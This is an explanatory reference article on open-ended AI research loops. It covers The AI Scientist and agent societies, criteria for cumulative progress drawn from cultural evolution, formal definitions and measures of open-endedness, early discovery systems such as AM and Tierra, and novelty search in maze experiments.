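# Open-ended AI research loops and whether they can produce cumulative scientific progress

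## What is an open-ended AI research loop?

An open-ended AI research loop is a system of AI programs that propose research ideas, test them, write up the results, add them to a shared record and then start again from that record, with no fixed end point. The best-known proposal is The AI Scientist, which turns an idea in machine learning into a finished paper. Researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the Vector Institute presented it in 2024. They suggested that such a system, run repeatedly, could work like the human scientific community, with later research building on earlier results. Whether it would has to be tested, because a loop can run for months and store thousands of papers without improving on its best result.

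### One turn of the cycle

The main component is a *language model*, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word or word fragment comes next. It writes by repeatedly choosing a next fragment based on those estimates. Computer code is text too, so the same model can write programs. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools over many steps. For example, it writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The *archive* stores the earlier ideas, programs or papers that the next cycle starts from. A *verifier* is a program that checks a result mechanically, such as a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows, or a script that runs a candidate program and measures its error.

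In an invented example, a loop starts with a short program that forecasts a town's electricity demand one day ahead, and with the town's records for 2023. An agent reads the archive, which so far holds only the starting program, and proposes using temperature in the forecast. It edits the program and runs it on the 2023 records, and the scoring script calculates an average error of 6.5%, down from 8.0%. The agent writes a short report on the change and its result. Another language model reviews the report and might object that the agent tried only one way of using temperature. The report, code, score and review all go into the archive. The next agent reads them and proposes adding public holidays to the improved program.

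Here, *research loop* means this repeated cycle, in which agents propose an idea, test it, record the result and use the record to choose the next idea. The last step matters most. If the second agent had gone back to the original program, the first agent's work would have been wasted, however good the report.

The speed of the cycle depends heavily on the verifier. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checks cost almost nothing and are often immediate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Machine learning is closer to mathematics and program search, since an experiment is usually just a program to run. But no script can settle whether a question was worth asking, so designers use an *automated reviewer*, a language model that grades papers as a human peer reviewer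 would. Its grades are judgements and can be wrong.

### The proposal and its older relative

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The AI Scientist* that their process can "in principle" repeat, developing ideas in an open-ended fashion and adding them to a growing archive of knowledge, "acting like the human scientific community". A process is *open-ended*, roughly, if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and possible for that observer to learn from. They contrasted their system with earlier automated research, such as searches for better network designs or new materials, in which people had set the boundaries of the search in advance. Sakana AI left out "in principle" when it announced the same work, writing that the process "is repeated". The qualifier matters because a successful first iteration is weak evidence that the hundredth will succeed.

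*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of the system in *Nature* in March 2026. According to UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), Jeff Clune, a UBC computer scientist and one of the project's leaders, still placed the community in the future. He expected that "with additional research" the system could give rise to "entire scientific communities of AI agents" whose discoveries could build on one another, and predicted that the next major scientific revolution would come once that happened.

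*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint from November in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, shared a preprint server for twelve weeks, reviewed each other's studies and founded a journal. According to Maier, the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new ideas. Communities of AI researchers therefore now exist, in the sense that many agents read and criticise each other's work. It is harder to establish whether such a community achieves anything that its members could not have achieved separately.

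The comparison with a scientific community is far older than language models. Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981), in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, looked to the history and philosophy of science for hints on how to build problem-solving programs. They held that science succeeds largely because many people work at the same time (concurrency) and hold different, often conflicting views (pluralism). They developed a variant of a programming language, Ether, that could imitate some of this, with different parts of a program proposing, supporting and opposing ideas at once. Hewitt later listed further features of such systems, including that nothing published disappears and that the origin of each piece of information stays on record. This permanent archive guarantees little by itself, because it can grow forever without its later entries being better than its early ones.

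### Pipelines, score loops and loops that choose their questions

People use the terms "loop" and "AI scientist" for at least three different arrangements, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A *pipeline*, the word Lu and colleagues use for The AI Scientist in the *Nature* article, runs once per paper. It may repeat many steps within a single project, for instance when an agent reruns failing code until it works. Running a pipeline a thousand times produces a thousand papers, but the last need not build on any of the earlier ones. The pipeline becomes a research loop only if the finished work goes into an archive and later projects draw on it.

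A loop that improves one fixed score does have inheritance, because each cycle starts from the best candidates so far, changes them, and keeps whatever scores higher. The electricity loop works this way, as do the mathematical searches that Zitnik credits with improving bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In these systems, though, a person has picked the problem and the measure of success, and the loop has no mechanism for detecting that a different problem has become more interesting.

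The most ambitious arrangement is a loop that also chooses its own questions. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes one that comes close, a population of about ten thousand agents called Research City. The agents belong to labs, and the lead agents write proposals to compete for computing time. A human "mayor" directed the city to improve the pretraining of language models (the first and longest stage of training) but named no technique. After reading the literature, the labs settled on "growth", which means building a large model out of a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. An early paper found a small gain but did not settle whether to count the compute used to train the small model. A different lab proposed rebuilding the experiment with that compute included, and reported that the grown model reached the same quality with about 30%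 less compute.

Nobody assigned that second experiment, which separates this case from a score loop. But the agents only partly chose their own questions. The mayor wrote each new call for proposals based on the labs' papers, and the population as a whole was following a human's research aim. When one call named no direction, some labs moved to topics unrelated to growth. Choosing one's own questions looks like a matter of degree here, and probably will in most systems where a human controls the budget.

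### The ratchet

Researchers who study human culture have argued for decades about what it takes for knowledge to accumulate. Their main metaphor is the ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, trace it to the psychologist Michael Tomasello. In his account, someone invents a primitive version of a tool or practice. A later user improves it, and others adopt the improvement, perhaps without changing it for many generations, until somebody improves it again. The group keeps each improvement, so nobody has to reinvent it. Over many rounds, this can produce things that no one could have invented alone.

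Mesoudi and Thornton give four minimum conditions for cumulative cultural evolution: a behaviour changes, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. A tradition can spread without meeting the last condition. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat has improved on the practice.

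Homing pigeons did better in an experiment by Sasaki and Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton review. One bird learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and continued this way for five "generations". These chains of birds ended up with shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had flown the same route repeatedly, so practice alone could not explain the difference. But the pigeons were improving only one trait towards a fixed optimum, the straight line home.

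Human culture has mostly escaped that kind of ceiling, partly because inventions create new things to improve. The design of rubber tyres, for example, was hardly a problem before the motor car. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes getting better at exploiting a given set of natural phenomena from exploiting more and more of them, and attributes the diversity and complexity of human culture to the latter.

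### Four tests for cumulative progress

The field has no agreed standard for when an AI research loop has made cumulative progress. This reference uses its own working criteria, the four tests below, which are adapted from the work on culture. From here on, *cumulative progress* means progress that passes all four.

*Descent* means that later results use earlier ones. A citation is poor evidence of this, since an agent can cite a paper it didn't use. A better test is to remove the earlier result and see whether the later one still works.

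*Validity* means that the gains hold on a *held-out evaluation*, a measurement on data or tasks that the loop never used to choose among results. The *in-loop score* is the measurement that the loop does use to decide what to keep. A loop that picks the highest of many scores will pick some that are high by luck, and over hundreds of cycles this luck can add up to a large apparent gain.

*Advantage* means that the loop beats *matched compute* spent without inheritance, where a rival method gets the same amount of computation but starts each attempt from scratch. This comparison serves the same purpose as the control birds. Mesoudi and Thornton's minimum conditions do not include it, but it seems indispensable for language models, because a model already has a great deal of human knowledge from its training and may not need the archive to find a good answer.

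*Continuation* means that the loop keeps making gains because its work opens up new questions. Pauses between gains are acceptable, as they are in Tomasello's account. A *plateau* is a long stretch in which the loop keeps running but its best result hardly improves. It counts more heavily against the loop the longer it lasts and the fewer new lines of work appear during it.

Suppose the electricity loop has run for 200 cycles. Its operators test the final program on the 2024 records, which no agent has seen. They also run 200 separate attempts, each with the budget of one cycle and each starting from the original program with an empty archive, and pick the one with the lowest error on the 2023 records. The results below are invented.

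| Program | Error on 2023 records (in-loop score) | Error on 2024 records (held-out evaluation) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Loop after 200 cycles | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Best of 200 separate attempts | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The loop meets the descent criterion, because its final program still contains the temperature term from the first cycle and the error jumps when the operators remove it. It also meets the validity criterion. The error fell by 4.0 points on the old records and by 3.6 on the new ones, so the agents fitted a few patterns specific to 2023, but most of the improvement holds on new data. The loop fails the advantage criterion because the separate attempts did just as well, probably because any language model has learned from its training data that electricity demand depends on temperature, weekends and holidays, and can include all three in its first program.

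If the error has also barely moved since cycle 120, while agents keep adjusting the same few terms, the loop fails on continuation too. To pass, it would need something like an agent noticing that the remaining errors fall on sunny days, asking how many roofs in the town have solar panels, and so starting a line of work that nothing in the original program suggested. The town has a much better forecast whether or not the loop passes. If the separate attempts had stalled at 6%, the loop would have passed on advantage but still failed on continuation, which is roughly the pigeons' situation.

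Real cases are harder to judge, usually because no one has yet run one of the comparisons. In Research City, descent is fairly clear, since one lab took up a question that another lab's paper had left open. Validity is in dispute because several labs that never exchanged messages tested the claim that growth pays for itself and did not all reach the same answer. The mayor has opened a new call for proposals to settle the disagreement. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with other ways of organising agents under matched compute, so its advantage is unknown, and it has run for too few rounds to judge continuation.

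## When does a search count as open-ended?

Applying the rough definition of open-endedness to a research loop requires measuring how new its results are to an observer and how much that observer can learn from them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure both in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They wanted one definition that would cover biological evolution, human technology and AI systems. The term "open-endedness" became prominent in artificial life, a field that builds evolving systems in software, and researchers there have argued about its meaning for decades. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still finds no full consensus.

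### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues start with a *system* that produces a sequence of *artifacts*, which can be programs, game strategies, scientific papers or anything else. An *observer* sees the artifacts in order and uses them to predict later ones. The *loss*, written ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the observer is about artifact T after seeing only the first t. Because the system may involve chance, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which is roughly the average over many identical copies of the system.

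The system shows *novelty* if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose the observer stops learning after artifact t. However badly they predict artifact T, they would predict some later artifact even worse. The search can have dull stretches, as long as something more surprising eventually follows.

The system is *learnable* if, for every t, t′ and T with t < t′ < T,

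E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays the same, and each extra piece of history the observer sees must improve their prediction of it.

A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both conditions. The invented numbers below show the pattern for a reader trying to predict what a laboratory's future papers will contain.

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 40 | Error on paper 60 | Error on paper 80 |
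|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The errors grow from left to right, which is novelty, and shrink from top to bottom, which is learnability.

The choice of loss also determines what counts as interesting. A reader who cares about methods but not fonts will use a loss that ignores fonts. The observer has to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, since otherwise they could discard the system's artifacts and judge a sequence they made up. This learnability condition is strict, because a single paper that fails to help would violate it. Hughes and colleagues mention a weaker version, in which extra history can fail to help as long as the probability of this stays below a small number δ.

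### Two televisions and a trained agent

A television that shows only random static is not open-ended, even though it is hard to predict. An observer first learns how bright the dots tend to be and how much they vary. After that, the remaining prediction error is pure chance and is the same for every future frame. Later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static does not meet the novelty requirement.

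If someone keeps switching the television to a random new channel, and each channel shows its own kind of noise, every switch can surprise the observer. But watching fifty earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so this television does not meet the learnability requirement.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model by itself is like the first television. It has learned from a fixed body of data, so an observer who can model that data will eventually find only chance variation in its output, though a human reader with limited memory might take a very long time to do so. They add that a model's output also depends on the text it receives, so in principle it could keep recombining ideas if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid. The archive and experiments in a research loop are meant to provide that check.

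Hughes and colleagues give AdA as an example of a system that was open-ended for a while. AdA is an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its training prioritized the tasks from which it could learn most. A person who followed successive versions of the agent would have kept seeing abilities they had not predicted, in an order that made sense. After about a month of training, the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. The original experiments support this explanation, since a larger agent and a larger set of tasks each helped AdA cope with a wider range of environments. In their terms, AdA is *finitely open-ended*, with a time horizon of about one month. An *infinitely open-ended* system would have to meet both conditions over any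 time horizon.

### Applying the definition to research papers

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to the papers of a research laboratory, with a student at another laboratory as the observer. The papers are novel to the student if, given what the student knows now, a more surprising one always comes later. Someone who knows only Newtonian mechanics would have trouble predicting Maxwell's equations, more trouble predicting quantum mechanics, and still more predicting today's particle physics. The papers are learnable if reading the earlier ones helps the student predict the later ones.

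The electricity loop from the previous section stops being open-ended for most observers well before it stops running. Once the agents only adjust the same few terms, an engineer who has read the first 120 reports can predict the next 80 quite well, and none of those is more surprising than the ones before it. A report about solar panels would surprise the engineer, though less if they had already read that the remaining errors fall on sunny days.

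Observers can disagree about whether the same sequence is open-ended. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs new but could not learn the principles behind them. An engineering student could find the designs both new and learnable, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surprised expert players for a long time, and they could learn from its moves. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never have found AlphaZero's strategies novel, and an average amateur would eventually have been unable to learn from them.

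Whether a search is open-ended depends on the observer, but Hughes and colleagues argue that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed, because an experimenter can test how well that observer predicts the next artifact. They suggest using human judges or language models as the observer. The choice matters a great deal for a research loop, because a language model that has read most of the published literature, a graduate student and a specialist may all reach different verdicts.

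A process can also meet this definition of open-endedness without being good science. A long-running fantasy series could keep surprising its readers while each volume helped them anticipate the next, and so could a series of papers about made-up experiments, if the made-up world were consistent. Novelty and learnability therefore do not establish that results are valid or that later results descend from earlier ones. Reading a loop's early papers may help someone predict its later ones simply because the same language model, with the same tendencies, wrote both. Novelty and learnability also do not guarantee that a search covers its subject. For example, researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

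### What a system needs in order to keep going

Sigaud and colleagues (2023) also defined open-endedness through an observer. In their definition, which Hughes and colleagues quote, a process is open-ended if, after any time t, it later produces something new from the observer's perspective. The two definitions largely agree, but Sigaud and colleagues define "new" less precisely and do not require the observer to learn. Television static might count as open-ended under their definition, depending on how one reads "new".

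Both definitions concern what a system produces, and they give little guidance on how to build one. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, approached the problem from the other side and proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolving system must satisfy:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial. On Earth an organism has to build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
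2. New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes could evolve only because trees already had.
3. Individuals must themselves determine where and how they interact with the world, since no designer could foresee which opportunities will arise.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how large or complex they can become.

They left open whether these four conditions are sufficient. They did not include a ranking of individuals by fitness, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, and a ranking may eliminate the ones that would.

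Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured creatures, to test the second condition. Each creature starts at the centre and gets one attempt to settle somewhere that matches its own colours. Those that succeed reproduce, and their bodies stay in place, giving later creatures new coloured places to settle. In the control runs, creatures could sense only the original coloured border and the white background, not each other. Each version ran ten times, five times from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions. The population spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the control runs. The creatures' paths varied about 2.5 times as much in one normal world as in its control, and 3.4 times as much in the other.

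This is good evidence that Chromaria needs the second condition, though a wider spread of paths is far from unending growth in complexity. In later experiments, Soros removed the first three conditions one at a time and found that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on all three.

The conditions carry over to research loops fairly well. The minimal criterion corresponds to the check a paper must pass before it enters the archive, and the second condition requires accepted papers to make new projects possible. A loop that only lowers one error score has a demanding criterion, but its results may never create new ways to meet that criterion.

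### Counting what persists

In 1992, long before these definitions, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced *evolutionary activity statistics* to measure whether an evolving system keeps producing useful innovations. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used them to compare an artificial world with the fossil record. The statistics are based on the assumption that evolution tends to keep what is useful, so whatever persists has probably been useful.

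The researcher first decides what to track, for instance genotypes (complete genetic descriptions) or families of species. In general terms these are the system's *components*. Each component i gets a counter aᵢ(t), which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Three statistics follow from the counters:

- *Diversity*, D(t), is the number of components present at time t.
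- *Mean activity* is the sum of all their counters divided by D(t).
- *New activity* is the sum of the counters that lie between two values, a₀ and a₁, again divided by D(t). The researcher chooses these values so that they mark the lowest ages at which survival is evidence of usefulness.

Suppose three genotypes are present and have existed for 9, 4 and 2 steps. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 15/3 = 5. If a₀ is 3 and a₁ is 5, only the second genotype's activity falls in that range, so new activity is 4/3, or about 1.3.

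Components can also survive by luck. To correct for this, Bedau and colleagues ran a *neutral shadow* next to the artificial world. The shadow copies the mutation rate and the timing of every birth and death, but picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. The researchers use the shadow to set a₀ and a₁. They also subtract its activity from that of the real run, and the remainder is evidence of adaptation. A research loop could have a similar control, in which each project starts from an archived paper chosen at random.

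The artificial world was John Holland's Echo, in which agents compete for resources and can fight, trade and mate. For the biosphere, Bedau and colleagues used two data sets, covering 7,111 families of organisms and 3,358 families of marine animals respectively. They found three kinds of long-term behaviour.

| Kind of activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
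| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at some moderate mutation rates |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil record |

The comparison is slightly uneven. The fossil record has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which by itself would make diversity appear to rise.

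A larger problem is that a system can pass the test without being impressive. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built a series of toy models that eventually showed unbounded activity, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that open-ended evolution must involve something more. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) considers the statistics the best test available but notes that they do not distinguish new activity that builds on earlier innovations from new activity that does not, so a system could score well without meeting the descent requirement.

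*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single classification with four measurements. *Change* tracks whether the successful genotypes differ from those at the previous check. *Novelty* counts successful genotypes that have never appeared before, so a system that cycles through old states scores on change but not on novelty. *Complexity* is the largest number of informative sites (positions where a substitution would affect fitness) in any one genotype. *Ecology* measures how many successful types coexist and how evenly the population divides among them.

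A neutral shadow is hard to build for many systems, so the toolbox also offers a simpler filter, which counts a genotype only if it still has descendants after a set number of generations. This filter is less thorough because some lineages survive by chance, but it does check for descendants rather than mere survival. Dolson and colleagues regard open-endedness as a matter of degree. Separate measurements suit that view because a loop might still be changing after it has stopped becoming more complex.

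### Novelty without lineage in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a population of language-model agents in which novelty and lineage did not go together. Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The agents need food, live for at most 100 time steps and can produce offspring. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, which may outlast them and which other agents can read, edit, move or destroy. The researchers give the agents no problem to solve. They created eight versions of the world and ran each five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until the population died out.

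Afterwards, other language models used the logs to rate the novelty of each note from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes in the same run, and the researchers averaged five ratings per note. The models also traced which earlier notes had influenced each new one. The longest chain of influence behind a note is its *lineage depth*. Novelty scores alone can be inflated. For example, "Hello, I'm alive!", a note from the first step of one run, scored 5.

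In the standard version, food was scarce. A second version had plentiful food and agents with a longer memory. In a third, agents could write notes but could not see existing ones. The complexity score combines measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and predictability.

| Version | Average survival (steps) | Highly novel notes | Average maximum lineage depth | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
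| Standard | 1,671 | 0.21% | 175 | 0.68 |
| Plentiful food, longer memory | 419 | 1.06% | 102 | 0.63 |
| Invisible notes | 2,251 | 0.12% | Shallow | 0.60 |

The share of highly novel notes was about five times as high in the version with plentiful food as in the standard version, but lineages were shallower and notes were less complex. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty without lineage did not accumulate or shape later development.

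The difference in run length weakens the comparison between the first two versions. With plentiful food, the populations died out in a quarter of the time, so their lineages had less time to grow. Relative to survival time, those lineages were deeper, with 102 links in 419 steps compared with 175 in 1,671 for the other version. A short run also makes a high share of novel notes more likely, because early notes have few predecessors to resemble. *TerraLingua* partly accounts for run length by measuring depth relative to the deepest lineage in each run, and the standard version still had the most notes far down a lineage. But food and memory changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

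The version with invisible notes is a cleaner test because it differs from the standard one in only one respect. Its populations survived longest of all but built no deep lineages. The lack of deep lineages is partly a result of the design, since agents can hardly extend notes they cannot read. Still, the result shows that a population can keep writing for thousands of steps without accumulating anything. Even in the standard version, the measurements cover only lineage and style, not whether later notes were more accurate or useful than earlier ones.

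### Two early searches that ran out

Programs that chose their own research questions existed long before language models. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) described one called the Automated Mathematician, or AM. It started with incomplete descriptions of basic concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and with 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for finding and judging new concepts. The heuristics added small tasks to a ranked list, with reasons for doing each one. For example, AM might look for a generalisation of prime numbers because they had turned out to be useful. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and theorems such as unique factorisation, which states that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way.

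AM also produced many useless concepts. One of them tests whether two objects are equal and then inserts the answer, true or false, into a third. AM eventually stopped making worthwhile discoveries. Lenat's first explanation was that it could not invent new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, so it had to explore number theory with rules suited to sets. There seemed to be a straightforward remedy: let the program explore heuristics too. His next program, EURISKO, did this and worked in eight areas, including the design of naval fleets.

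EURISKO slowed down too. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown offered a different explanation for AM's early success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new ones by small edits to the code. Lisp fits elementary mathematics so well that a small edit often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. For example, one Lisp program tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then repeating the test on the rest. Without the comparison of elements, the program tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

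This luck did not extend to other subjects. Heuristics were long pieces of Lisp, and a random edit to a long program usually produces nonsense. For EURISKO, Lenat had to design a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of small parts so that edits would make sense again. Some of the system's apparent creativity therefore came from Lenat's choice of representation. Haase (1987) concluded from this work in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a close connection between the form of its representations and their meaning. He also noted that, despite AM's promise, "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

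Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, had no heuristics and no notion of interestingness. Its creatures were short computer programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray supplied a single self-copying ancestor. Evolution soon produced parasites, shorter programs that had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' code instead. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Ray designed none of these later programs. But surprises became rarer, and Tierra settled into variations on existing strategies. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* (Standish, 2000) reports that Bedau applied his statistics to Tierra and Echo and found that neither belonged to the unbounded class.

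*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) observes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Researchers have proposed three main causes, which often occur together.

A *fixed representation* makes some discoveries easy and puts others out of reach. Lenat and Brown diagnosed this problem, and it is also why Soros and Stanley require that the representation set no limit on complexity. A *fixed environment* offers only so much to adapt to. Tierra's programs ran on a simple virtual machine that rewarded fast and reliable copying, and AdA's billions of tasks were still variations within one simulated world. The third cause is a *lack of new problems*, which occurs when solutions do not create further problems to solve. Parasites kept new problems coming in Tierra for a while, because each new strategy was a problem for the other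 programs, but that small world allowed only limited possibilities.

The evidence for the three causes differs in quality. The explanations for why AM and Tierra stalled were proposed afterwards, and nobody can be sure that a richer environment would have kept Tierra going. The evidence from AdA is better, because its developers varied the number of tasks and the size of the agent and observed the effects. Chromaria is the most direct evidence for the third cause, because Soros and Stanley removed the new opportunities and left the rest of the world unchanged. Language models considerably weaken the first cause, because they can write programs and text on almost any subject and most of their edits make sense. They do not by themselves remove the other two causes, and today's research agents also reach plateaus.

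### Can a finite run show open-endedness?

A basic objection to all such assessments is that no finite run can confirm or refute that a system is open-ended. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives a typical formal definition, in which a system is open-ended if for every time t there is a later time t′ at which its complexity is greater. A system that has set new complexity records for a thousand cycles may never set another, and a system on a long plateau may be about to leave it. The novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues has the same form, and Bedau and colleagues define "unbounded" as a limit when time goes to infinity, which nobody can observe.

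Learnability is a little easier to test. A finite run cannot prove it either, but one clear case where more history made the observer's predictions worse would refute the strict version.

The usual reply is to ask only whether a search is open-ended over a limited period. Hughes and colleagues allow for a time horizon, as in their verdict on AdA, and an experiment can check a claim about one month of training. Biologists face a similar limit, since life on Earth will not last forever. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* describes biological evolution as "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, because the space of possible organisms is so large that novelty can be expected to continue.

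The reply works, but an assessor also has to state how long a wait for the next surprise is acceptable, because every finite sequence contains a most surprising artifact with nothing more surprising after it. Dolson and colleagues warn against the common practice of judging from a graph whether a line has flattened. They recommend finding the mathematical curve that fits the data best and checking whether it has an upper limit. Researchers did this for a laboratory experiment in which populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved for more than 60,000 generations, and a curve without an upper limit fitted the growth in fitness best. The method helps, but it still extrapolates. Over a short run, a curve that rises ever more slowly without an upper limit can look almost the same as one approaching a limit.

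For the electricity loop, a testable claim might be that over 200 cycles an engineer kept finding changes they had not predicted, never waited more than 30 cycles for a more surprising one, and predicted changes more accurately the more reports they had read. Whether the next 200 cycles would go the same way is a separate question that depends on whether the loop still has new problems to work on and a way to represent their solutions.

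## How do open-ended algorithms avoid dead ends?

A search can get stuck because of which solutions it keeps, even if it has plenty of problems left to work on and a good way to represent solutions. Most search programs keep whatever scores best on a fixed goal, the *objective*. They can end up at a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves even though much better solutions exist elsewhere. A problem is *deceptive* when following the objective leads the search to such a point. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like the wrong direction.

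Pushing inwards is a *stepping stone*, a result that may have little value in itself but makes a later, better result reachable. Open-ended algorithms try to keep stepping stones without knowing in advance which will be useful.

### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in two-dimensional mazes. A small neural network steers the robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of these networks and breeds from those with the highest scores. In the ordinary version, a network scores higher the closer its robot stops to the goal in a straight line. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well. To find the real route, the search has to pass through places that score much worse.

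*Novelty search* ignores the goal when it picks parents. It scores each robot by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new robot's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive. The researcher chooses k and the distance measure. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops, and dist is the squared distance between two stopping places. If ρ is above a set threshold, the behaviour enters the archive permanently.

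Suppose k is 3. One robot stops in a dead end that many others have already reached, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its three nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 2. Another turns back and stops in an unexplored corridor, at distances of 40, 50 and 60, so its novelty is 50. The second robot is much more likely to become a parent, even if it is further from the goal.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze and evaluated up to 250,000 robots per run. As a control, they also picked parents at random.

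| How the algorithm picks parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as selecting for closeness, 18,274 on average compared with 56,334. When the task was teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, robots produced by novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

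In another variation, Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because a robot on the right route could look the same as one in a dead end. So novelty search still needs human judgement to describe behaviour in a way that keeps the useful differences.

### Picbreeder and the trouble with pure novelty

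The stepping-stone argument grew out of Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's research group. Visitors chose the computer-generated pictures they liked, and the site produced variations on them. They could also publish a picture for others to continue from. Stanley once started with a picture of an alien's face and ended up with a car, after the eyes had gradually turned into wheels. He had not been looking for a car, and someone who was would probably not have started with a face. He and Lehman tell this story in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), where they argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal.

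The Picbreeder story suffers from selection bias. Anyone who traces a good picture back through its ancestors may find an odd one that turned out to matter, but won't see all the odd pictures that led nowhere. Picbreeder offers no way to tell in advance which useless-looking pictures will become stepping stones.

Lehman and Stanley tested what happens when useless novelty is easy to find. They removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so robots could wander into empty space. In 100 runs, novelty search solved this maze only 5 times. Selection for closeness to the goal solved it twice, which is not a significant difference. Robots could earn a high novelty score just by stopping at a new spot outside, without learning anything about getting through the maze.

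A large number of possible behaviours does not by itself cause this failure. In another test, Lehman and Stanley kept the walls but described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one. This made far more distinct behaviours possible, yet novelty search did about as well as before. The walls helped because a robot had to learn to get around them before it could do anything new. Research projects face few such constraints. If the electricity loop rewarded only novelty, it could fill its archive with forecasts based on the phase of the moon or the number of letters in the day's name.

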